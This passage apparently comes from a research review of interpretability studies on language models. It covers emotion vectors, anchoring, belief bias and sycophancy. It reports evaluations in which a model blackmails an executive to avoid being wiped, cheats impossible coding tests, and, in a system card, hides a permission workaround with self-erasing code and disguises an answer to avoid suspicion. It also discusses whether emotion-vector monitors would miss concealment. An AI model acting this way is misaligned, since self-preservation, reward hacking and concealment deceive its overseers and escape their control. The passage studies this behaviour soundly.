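A model may reliably detect injections without being able to rate its mood accurately. An injection is a large disturbance that doesn't fit the context, whereas rating a mood requires the model to identify one ordinary state and report how strong it is.

The timing also differs. In most injection experiments, the researcher keeps adding the vector while the model reads the question and answers, so the question can't erase it. Nothing similar maintains a mood from the previous reply, so the question could erase it. The scale matters too, because a model that notices nothing can sensibly default to "no", but a scale from 0 to 9 has no digit for "I can't tell".

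Both kinds of test have been run on Gemma 3 27B. At the setting used in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model detected about 39% of injected concepts with no false positives. Martorell and Bianchi compared a compressed version's self-ratings with probe readings taken before the question. The associations were 0.16 for wellbeing, 0.06 for impulsivity, and −0.06 for both interest and focus.

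## Do emotion-like behaviors have emotion-like internal causes?

A language model can show emotion-like behavior without being asked how it feels. For example, it may write an alarmed reply to a user in danger, or start cheating on a coding task after several failures. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used probes, steering and behavioral tests, all on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for internal causes of such behavior.

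The researchers conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and acts like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause this. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

### From stories to vectors

The study began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and circumstances.

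Sofroniew and colleagues built a vector for each emotion by averaging the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, averaging again over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracting the mean across emotions. The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues. They took the directions along which those activations varied most, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector. The uncorrected vectors gave noisier readings but the same qualitative results.

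On a large collection of text unrelated to the stories, each vector was most active on passages that conveyed its emotion. For example, a prompt about a dog's death activated "sad". But such prompts contain sad words, so the researchers also wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says that they feel great and the pain is gone after taking Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, especially just before the model's reply.

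The cheerful wording was the same in both versions, so the vector must respond to what the dose means. But fear and danger both increase with the dose, so the test can't show which one the vector represents.

### What the model prefers

The next experiment tested whether the vectors are related to the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between each pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Admitting uncertainty scored highest, at 2,885, and giving instructions for a mass casualty attack scored lowest, at 521.

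They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the vectors activated on the words describing the activity. Activation of "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of "hostile" at −0.74.

To test for a causal effect, they steered the model with each of 35 emotion vectors on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would win about 77% of comparisons with one that previously had the same score. Across the 35 vectors, each vector's correlation with preference predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85). This agreement is informative because good probes often steer poorly.

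Harmful activities account for part of the correlation with preference. Sixteen of the 64 activities belong to the categories "unsafe" and "misaligned", and most of these have low scores and little "blissful" activation. Without them, the published values give correlations of about 0.49 for "blissful" and −0.51 for "hostile". Some of the remaining activities fit the pattern poorly. For example, working on something boring activated "blissful" about as much as learning about new topics did, but scored 879 points lower.

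The steering dose was also very high, at 0.5, or half the typical length of a residual stream vector. The natural activations of "blissful" ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038 across all 64 activities. If those values are on the same scale as the dose, the dose was about nine times the width of that range. In the appendix, the researchers asked the steered model to describe defrauding elderly people. At a dose of 0.3, it called this a delightful activity. At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The higher score may therefore partly reflect the model evaluating a different activity, rather than a stronger preference for the original one.

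Even a natural dose would not show what kind of state drives the choice. Williams argues in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that tests like this don't distinguish states that work like pleasant and unpleasant feelings from preferences, value judgments or role-play. A model that judges fraud to be wrong would avoid it even if it had nothing like an unpleasant reaction.

### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on misbehavior used much weaker steering. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that it will be wiped in seven minutes, that only an executive named Kyle can prevent this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the test so often that it never blackmailed Kyle.

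The other test measured reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks without solving the task as intended. It used seven coding tasks with checks that no legitimate solution can pass. One task requires a function to add up a list impossibly fast. The model can cheat by sampling a few entries, assuming the whole list is evenly spaced, and applying a formula.

The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one blackmail scenario and on the list task.

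| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added at 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted at 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added at 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted at 0.05 | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% with it at +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range.

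The unsteered model's activations followed a similar pattern. In one coding transcript, "desperate" activation rose as the checks failed and dropped when the model's cheat passed them. The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" activation. Six prompts are a small sample, and some of the activation came from Kyle's emailed plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. The activation just before the model's response is better evidence, and it had the same relationship to blackmail.

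Other emotions don't fit the simple story that negative feelings lead to bad behavior:

- Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail.
- Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.
- Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a dose of about 0.025 and then reduced it. At 0.1, an enraged Alex told the whole company about the affair, which isn't technically blackmail but isn't an improvement either.
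- Adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic.

Most of these effects have a human parallel. For example, nervous people hesitate and furious people plan badly. But human emotions have so many effects that someone could probably have found a parallel for the opposite results too. The predictions for "desperate" and "calm" are more convincing because the researchers had seen those vectors' activations change with the rate of blackmail before they steered with them.

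### How good were the controls?

Sofroniew and colleagues report no random-direction control for these experiments. Several other comparisons partly make up for this.

Adding the "desperate" direction increased misbehavior and subtracting it reduced misbehavior, while "calm" had the opposite effects. General damage to the model would more likely have similar effects whether a direction was added or subtracted. This argument doesn't apply to "happy" and "sad", because adding either one reduced blackmail. The researchers take this to mean that pleasantness or unpleasantness alone doesn't drive the behavior. But blackmail takes planning, so any sufficiently large disturbance might reduce it, and only testing random directions could rule that out.

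A separate experiment in the appendix comes closest to testing an alternative to the ordinary emotion vectors. The researchers built "deflection" vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, such as someone who desperately wanted a promotion but calmly discusses a colleague getting it. These vectors were nearly at right angles to the ordinary ones, and steering with them had little or no effect on blackmail. So not every vector built from emotional text makes the model more likely to blackmail. There is no such comparison for reward hacking.

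In another appendix test, the researchers checked whether steering merely imports the content of the stories. They asked the steered model, "What just happened?" It mostly answered that the conversation had just begun, sometimes in a tone that matched the vector, and didn't invent events from the stories.

A steering strength of 0.05 seems reasonable because it is strong but not far outside what the model produces without steering. On a set of emotionally challenging and neutral prompts, the vectors' average activations just before a reply ranged from about −0.04 to 0.05.

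Subtracting the "desperate" vector stopped the blackmail, but it may have done more than take desperation away. The opposite of this vector promotes words like "pleased" and "enjoying", so the model may have ended up in a contented state that an unsteered Alex would never be in. The study did not replace the "desperate" component with its average on neutral text, which would have been a better test of whether the unsteered model blackmails Kyle because of this vector. The study shows that the vectors can change serious misbehavior, but its evidence that they normally cause it is weaker.

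### Whose emotion is it, and how long does it last?

Alex's reasoning and Kyle's panicked emails activate the same "desperate" vector. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's emotion. Neither set was specific to the Assistant, and replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same directions.

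The user's emotion can still be distinguished from the Assistant's by where in the text the vectors are active. When the user's expected emotion differed from the Assistant's, activations at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activations just before the reply were strongly correlated with those during it (r = 0.87). For monitoring the Assistant, it is therefore better to measure the vectors just before the reply than to average them over a whole conversation.

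The vectors also don't seem to represent a lasting mood. They mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers tried to find a more persistent signal by training a probe on dialogues where characters hid their emotion or talked about something else. Depending on the type of dialogue, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

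A transformer may not need a persistent signal, because attention lets it recompute the relevant emotion from earlier tokens when needed. If so, a model could act consistently upset without any one activation staying high. This may also partly explain why questions about mood shifted probe scores so much in the self-rating experiments.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with emotions in people and animals and finds only partial support for calling the representations emotions. A biological emotion reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the findings show only that Claude's representations change its output.

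Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behavior. They don't address whether the model has subjective experiences, and they suggest that whether it has emotions in the human sense may not matter for predicting its behavior. Their public statements have sometimes been bolder. Williams quotes Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the study, as speaking of "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

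### What the replications cover

Researchers without access to Claude have mainly tested how the vectors are arranged. In the original study, the direction along which the 171 vectors differed most accounted for 26% of their variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second direction correlated at 0.66 with arousal, or intensity. This didn't surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who expect that even a simple analysis of the emotion words might give a similar result.

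van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated this with two small open models and nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the main direction's correlation with pleasantness reached 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Choosing the best of 30 to 40 layers makes these figures look somewhat better than they are, and the layers differed a lot. The correlation was near zero in the first half of Apertus, while in Gemma it peaked early and then collapsed.

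The result for arousal depended on whether Apertus or Gemma wrote the stories. Neither model's correlation exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but both exceeded 0.40 with Gemma's. So some apparent properties of a model's emotional representations may come from the stories instead.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the original procedure to a version of Gemma-2-27B that had not been trained as an assistant, using stories with the same source and design. This makes the models easier to compare, but it also carries over any bias in the stories. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found directions for pleasantness and arousal. It concludes that the agreement between independent studies strengthens the evidence for coherent representations of emotion in language models.

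These studies make it unlikely that the arrangement is unique to Claude. But none of them repeats the blackmail or reward-hacking experiments, which are the main evidence for the claim that emotion-like representations cause misbehavior.

### The situational-context hypothesis

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes a rival explanation of the vectors. The model might represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action, and then behave as agents in such situations usually do in its training text. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would capture them too, and the "desperate" vector might mostly represent having few options left.

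On this account, an emotion vector is a projection of the situation, so it loses information. Suppose the model represents a situation with two numbers, one for how few options remain and one for whether anyone is watching. A situation with few options might be (3, 4) when someone is watching and (3, −4) when nobody is. If the "desperate" vector lies along the first dimension, its probe score is 3 in both cases, although the model might cheat only when nobody is watching.

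The design of the stories only partly separates feelings from circumstances. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so the "desperate" vector can't simply represent eviction notices. But stories on the same topic also differ in the characters' circumstances. In the sample stories for "desperate", one man has lost his job and his wife, and another goes to a pawn shop as a last resort after his rent check bounces. In a sample story for "calm", a man's surprise party falls through and he is glad of the extra time for work. The writer made characters desperate largely by taking away their options, so subtracting the average story leaves both the feeling and the circumstances in the vector.

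Peiris finds support for this account in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The card has separate analyses of destructive actions, distress after failing at a task, and covering up wrongdoing.

In the first analysis, as Peiris describes it, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Vectors for negative emotions and some personality traits made the model deliberate more and act less destructively. Because paranoia, an emotional state, and perfectionism, a trait, had similar effects, Peiris suggests that both vectors shift the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. That is possible, but the two vectors could also produce the same behavior through different causes, just as paranoid people and perfectionists both check their work for different reasons.

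In the second, "desperate" rose while the model failed at a task and dropped once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. During one attempt at an unprovable statement, it rose, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing. But people's emotions depend on what they believe. A student who thinks a proof is finished will be satisfied whether or not it is correct, and someone who gets away with a trick may be relieved.

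A result on preferences is harder to reconcile with the earlier study. In Sonnet 4.5, the emotions whose vectors best predicted preference were mostly pleasant, and intense emotions tended to predict it less well. According to Peiris, the card reports that emotion activations on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 across models, but with pleasantness only at −0.14 to 0.22. The card interprets this as heightened engagement rather than positive feeling. Differences between the tasks used may explain the conflict, especially since harmful activities contributed so much to the original correlations. Still, the conflict makes it risky to infer from these vectors that a model enjoys what it chooses.

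### Does composed cheating rule out desperation?

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with the "desperate" vector on the list task, it cheated without any visible sign of desperation. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, amplifying it should have made the cheating visibly desperate.

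The model's composed tone while cheating is weak evidence about what caused the cheating. A desperate employee can falsify a report in neutral prose, and a vector may likewise affect which solution the model picks without affecting its wording, particularly in code. In the blackmail test, the same vector at the same strength did produce frantic reasoning, in which Alex concluded that a threat was its only chance to survive. The composed cheating does count a little against applying the term "functional emotion" as the study defines it, because the definition includes emotional expression.

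The published rates contradict Peiris's later claim that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not the outcome. Reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% across the range of steering strengths, and on the list task the outcome changed while the tone stayed the same. Peiris acknowledges elsewhere in the note that the steering increased reward hacking. Peiris may have meant that adding the "desperate" vector and subtracting the "calm" vector led to the same outcome in different tones, which is true but doesn't show that either vector was ineffective.

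The steering results also conflict with the claim that the situation causes both desperation and cheating, with no causal link between the two. Adding the vector made cheating more common even though the task was unchanged, so something in the vector affects the decision. The vector could still represent a feature of the situation, such as having few options left, rather than desperation.

In the printed blackmail transcripts, the unsteered model noted that it would be wiped in about seven minutes and that only Kyle controlled the process, then decided that no email required a reply. With "desperate" added, it listed the same facts, considered accepting its fate, reasoning with Kyle and asking others for help, and rejected all three in favor of a threat. Steering didn't distort the model's description of the facts, which fits the emotional explanation slightly better. But it did make the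 model treat its situation as a problem with few solutions, and steering could also have that effect by strengthening a representation of "few options left" rather than one of desperation.

Peiris also objects that the emotional account explains destructive actions by positive emotions and cheating by desperation, so almost any result would fit it. The situational account is just as flexible. Unless someone specifies the situations and their predicted effects in advance, its proponents can explain each result by naming a suitable situation afterward.

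### Which test would separate the two accounts?

The card's third analysis covers episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one, it worked around a permission restriction with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious. Peiris reports that Anthropic studied these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, such as those for concealment and avoiding suspicion, and with a tool that describes activations in words. The card doesn't report emotion vectors for these episodes.

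Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in these episodes, which would require little new work. If the vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the representations that matter for concealment lie outside the space of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as real-time monitors, which in that case would miss concealment, the behavior that is most important to catch.

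But flat emotion-vector readings during concealment wouldn't show that the situational account of "desperate" is correct. Sofroniew and colleagues never claimed that emotions cause all misbehavior, so desperation could still cause cheating even if concealment is unemotional. Active emotion vectors wouldn't show which account is correct either, since both are consistent with them.

A second proposal is to measure autoencoder features during failed tasks. If features related to reward hacking become active before or at the same time as the "desperate" component, Peiris would conclude that desperation is a correlate of the situation rather than a cause of the hack. The timing can't show this by itself, because in people, recognizing that every option has failed comes before desperation and helps cause it, and the desperation may then affect what they do. To find out whether the model works this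 way, researchers would have to hold the "desperate" component constant while the situation gets worse and see whether cheating still increases.

The third check compares the directions of features and emotion vectors. For Mythos Preview, a feature for unsafe and risky code had a cosine of about 0.13 with the closest emotion vectors, which were for negative, intense emotions. Two random directions in a space with 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so 0.13 suggests a real but small overlap. Peiris suggests computing the same cosine for the concealment features. A low value wouldn't show that those features and the emotion vectors are unrelated in use, because directions at right angles can still be active at the same time.

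A more decisive experiment would vary the emotion and the situation separately. Researchers could build one vector from pairs of stories with identical events, in which one character is desperate and the other is calm. They could build a second from unemotional text about shrinking options, such as a scheduling program with one free slot left. They could then steer the model on the impossible coding tasks with each vector, and with the part of each that the other doesn't share, to see which one increases cheating. The emotion and the situation may be entangled, since the study's vector for hidden desperation was active on programming and word puzzles with many constraints, where nobody was hiding anything.

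Anthropic's later work shows that internal states other than emotions are also relevant. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports internal evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. An emotion vector could miss that awareness, and a model could have it while calm.

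## What produces human-like cognitive biases inside a model?

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. People who had first seen the number 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who had seen 65 gave 45%. Language models also show this effect, which psychologists call anchoring, but we can't tell from a model's answers alone how the number changes its estimate.

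Suppose the correct answer to a question is 27 days, and a model reads beforehand that a slot machine stopped on 49. At least three computations could move its answer toward 49:

- **Copying.** The model tends to repeat numbers from the prompt. The answer 49 becomes more likely, but 33 and 40 don't, and the effect disappears if 49 isn't an available answer.
- **A shifted estimate.** The number changes the quantity the model computes. Values between 27 and 49 become more likely, whether or not 49 is available.
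- **Evidence.** The model treats 49 as a hint. The same values become more likely, but the effect should shrink if the prompt says the number is random or if the model is confident in its own answer.

The average answer rises in all three cases, so a study that reports only the average can't separate them.

Some behavioral results favor the evidence account. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions and found anchoring on 22% to 61% of them, depending on the model. For 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. For the other 40, the anchor came in an unrelated sentence. GPT-4o showed anchoring on 37% of the first set and 13% of the second, as one would expect if it gave more weight to numbers that seemed relevant. However, the two sets had different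 questions and different criteria for anchoring.

Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confidence also matters. Models can resist anchors when confidently wrong, while models with low confidence are susceptible even when accurate. This fits the evidence account too, but a weak tendency to copy the anchor could also explain it, since that tendency would have the most influence when a model is nearly undecided.

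### Activation patching and its fast approximation

Activation patching tests which parts of a model carry an effect by moving activations from one run to another. For the slot machine example, it has four steps:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model the prompt with a meaningless string in place of 49, and record its activations.
2. **Altered run.** Give it the prompt with 49.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the altered run, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run. This could be the output of one attention head, which is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention step. The later layers then process the result as usual.
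4. **Comparison.** Measure how far the answer has moved back toward the clean run.

The comparison needs a score. One option is m, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the anchor, where a logit is the number a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. A lower m means that the anchor has become more competitive. The share of the effect that the patch restores is:

share restored = (m patched − m altered) / (m clean − m altered)

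If m is 2.0 in the clean run, 0.5 in the altered run and 1.4 in the patched run, the patch restores 0.9/1.5, or 60%. The shares for different components don't have to add up to 100%. For example, if two heads carry the same information, patching either one might restore most of the effect.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the interpretation can also depend on how the researcher alters the prompt and how they measure the answer. It recommends altering the prompt by replacing tokens with different ones, because some other methods seem to put the model in states it wouldn't normally reach.

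A survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes causal methods of this kind as rigorous but computationally intensive. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, so patching each one takes 784 runs per pair of prompts, and there are many more paths between components than there are components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

change in m ≈ (clean activation − altered activation) · (gradient of m)

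The gradient measures how much m would change for a small change in each entry of the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, which differ between the runs by 0.5 and −0.2, and the gradient is (2.0, 1.0). The estimated change is 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.8, or 53% of the gap, compared with 60% from actual patching. The estimate is off because m doesn't change linearly with the activation. A more careful version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

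### Three attempts to locate anchoring

Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten questions that had shown anchoring. Their clean run contained the anchor. In the altered run, they added noise to the anchor, to the words "higher" and "lower", and to the subject of the question. They then restored one activation at a time and measured how much closer the model's predictions came to the clean run. The anchor's tokens mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the subject's tokens did. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early layers.

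The early effect has a simpler explanation. The model produces its answer at the last token, so attention has to carry information about the anchor to that token. Once that has happened, restoring the anchor's own tokens can't help, even if later layers still use the number to form a biased estimate. The measure also registers any change in the prediction, whether or not it is toward the anchor.

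*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the influence of part of the prompt rather than part of the model. The study split each prompt into four fields, one of which was the anchor, and ran six models of up to 7 billion parameters on all 16 combinations of fields. The possible answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to a combination of the other fields.

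Higher anchors usually raised the expected answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical difference across models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But the anchor's average contribution didn't always rise with the expected answer, and in GPT-Neo-125M it often fell instead. Valencia-Clavijo takes this to mean that anchoring in behavior doesn't imply a stronger contribution from the anchor.

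That conclusion depends on averaging over all 101 answers. Suppose an anchor of 65 raises the log-probability of every answer above 50 by 1 and lowers that of every answer below 50 by 1, while an anchor of 10 does the reverse. The two anchors would produce very different estimates, but each anchor's average contribution would be zero. The divergence may therefore come from the summary measure. Valencia-Clavijo doesn't claim to have found an internal mechanism.

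In the most detailed study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine gave one of the anchors, and the control prompt replaced it with a string of Xs of the same token length. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

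All four models shifted toward the anchors on average. The Qwen assistant shifted most, by 14% of the range of options for low anchors and 20% for high ones, while the raw Llama model shifted by only about 4%. Owusu and colleagues then used attribution patching to rank the paths between components. They tested the ranking by keeping the top 5% of paths at their control values and setting everything else to its values from the anchored run. This recovered between 41% and 107% of the difference in m, depending on the model and anchor, while random sets of paths recovered almost nothing. Selecting whole components worked less well than selecting paths.

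Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top paths, and paths found with one usually worked for the other. Training mattered more. For low anchors, the raw Qwen model and the Qwen assistant also shared about two-thirds of their top paths. But when tested in the raw model, its own paths recovered 92% of the difference, while the assistant's recovered only 29%. So two sets of paths can overlap heavily and still have different effects.

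| Study | What it changes | What it locates |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Noise on selected tokens | Anchor tokens matter before the middle layers of a Llama model |
| Valencia-Clavijo | Which prompt fields are present | Influence of the anchor field, which varies by model |
| Owusu and colleagues | Anchor number or a string of Xs | Paths in the earlier layers of Llama and the middle to late layers of Qwen |

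The studies partly agree where they can be compared. The early effect in Llama appears with both designs, but the Qwen result shows that the effect isn't a general property of anchoring in language models.

None of them establishes whether the models copy the number, shift an estimate or treat the number as evidence. In the multiple-choice task, the anchor is always one of the options, so a path that matches the slot machine's number to the same number in the list would lower m and would work equally well for low and high anchors. But copying doesn't explain everything, because when Owusu and colleagues offered only two options, the Qwen assistant moved away from the slot machine's number on average. Leaving the anchor out of a nine-option list would be a better test, because copying couldn't then make the neighboring values more likely.

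### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not they are true. People show belief bias when they judge an argument by how plausible its conclusion is.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) made an early attempt to find the cause in a model in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, which studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the logits of C and B. They then patched between this prompt and one with a different letter in place of the second B, and found a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. Early heads push the output toward B by repeating the first premise. A head in the middle of the network then suppresses B, which has appeared twice, and later heads carry C to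 the end of the text.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit alone reproduced the model's performance on arguments written with letters and on arguments written in words with true premises. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", removing the circuit still hurt performance, but the circuit alone couldn't restore it. Something outside the circuit therefore affects how the model handles implausible content, and Kim and colleagues suggest it is a set of heads carrying world knowledge.

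In another test, they changed the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. The change made no difference on average with letters, but with words it reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by widely varying amounts. The model only has to complete a sentence in this task, so the results don't show how it judges validity.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested such judgments in ten newer models. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy when it answered without reasoning first.

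| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausibility changes accuracy by 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 points for invalid ones. The content effect is the average of these two differences, 34.8 points, or 0.348. It would be 0 if plausibility had no influence and 1 if plausibility determined every answer.

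Bertolazzi and colleagues built a validity direction from the difference between a model's activations on arguments it called valid and those it called invalid. They built a plausibility direction the same way from statements it called true and false. In the two main models, these directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the validity direction was much less similar to directions for two other classification tasks. Steering with the plausibility direction in some late layers changed most of the validity judgments, and steering with the validity direction also changed plausibility judgments. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect (the tendency to judge an argument's validity by its plausibility) was larger when the two directions were more similar.

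They conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility. But "valid" and "true" are both positive verdicts, so the directions for validity and plausibility might both partly encode approval. The comparison tasks ask whether a request is harmful and whether one category includes another, and their answers don't correspond to approval and rejection in the same way. A direction for judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control, because "grammatical" is also a positive verdict.

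Similar directions also aren't enough to produce the bias. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned in writing before answering, its content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096. Yet across the models, the directions were about equally similar with and without written reasoning. If this similarity causes the bias, written reasoning must weaken its effect on the answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by adding to the model's activations the difference between its average activations in the validity and plausibility tasks. At the best layer, the content effect fell to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B, while accuracy rose slightly. They take this as further support for their account, but the added vector could also work by specifying more clearly which of the two questions the model has to answer.

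### A correction that may only move the verdict

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between correct answers and errors caused by plausibility. The vector helped in six of eight models when the prompt contained no examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 78% to 85% and the content effect fell from 0.31 to 0.14.

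In two of the six models, subtracting the vector gave the best results, though this should hurt if the vector represented better reasoning. Valentino and colleagues found that the sign determined whether accuracy rose on valid or on invalid arguments. This resembles the entailment experiment described earlier, in which a vector built from successes and failures changed the verdict without improving the reasoning.

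They then chose the sign of the steering vector for each argument by a majority vote among the stored examples, labeled valid or invalid, whose activations were nearest to the argument's. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points, including in models that hadn't responded to the fixed vector. But the vote is itself a classifier trained on the correct labels, and it determines the direction of steering. The gain therefore doesn't show that steering repaired the process that causes belief bias. It does show that the activations contain information about validity even when the model answers wrongly, which is another case of decodable information going unused.

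### Yielding to pushback

A model that gives a correct answer may abandon it when the user objects. It could be deferring to the user, or treating the objection as evidence that it made a mistake. Emotion-related representations may also contribute, since steering Claude toward "calm" made it more sycophantic.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behavior in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 568 trivia questions and four kinds of pushback, such as simple doubt and an appeal to an expert, each worded five ways. For each question on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes held firm, they subtracted its activations when it held firm from its activations when it switched, then averaged the differences.

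Before collecting data, the researchers decided to call a direction usable only if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold from shuffled labels. The direction's AUROC exceeded the shuffled-label threshold in seven models, but it also reached 0.70 in only the three largest. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer in three models.

| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Switches to a wrong answer before removal | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
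|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions contained information about whether the model would yield, but removing them had a detectable effect only in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe, but not statistical significance, predicts whether its direction has a causal effect.

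The data support the point about significance better than the point about quality. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The 14-billion-parameter model would have been a fourth case. Its direction passed the test, so the plan required removing that direction, but the researchers postponed this to limit spending.

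The controls also leave some doubt about the positive result. The negative control was the weak direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which can't show what removing an arbitrary direction from Qwen2.5-7B would do. Each question appeared only once with each kind of pushback, so every comparison between yielding and holding firm also compared different kinds of pushback. Some attention heads in the first layer could partly distinguish the two outcomes, although at that point they can reflect little more than the wording. Aamir and Bin Adil later built a separate direction for each kind of pushback. These directions all pointed somewhat the same way, which suggests that the main direction doesn't only detect wording.

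Qwen2.5-7B switched to a wrong answer more often after simple doubt than after an emotional objection, while Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite. The same behavior may therefore have different causes in different models. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three-quarters of the switches remained after removal, and Aamir and Bin Adil say they haven't located the mechanism.

### Framing and position bias

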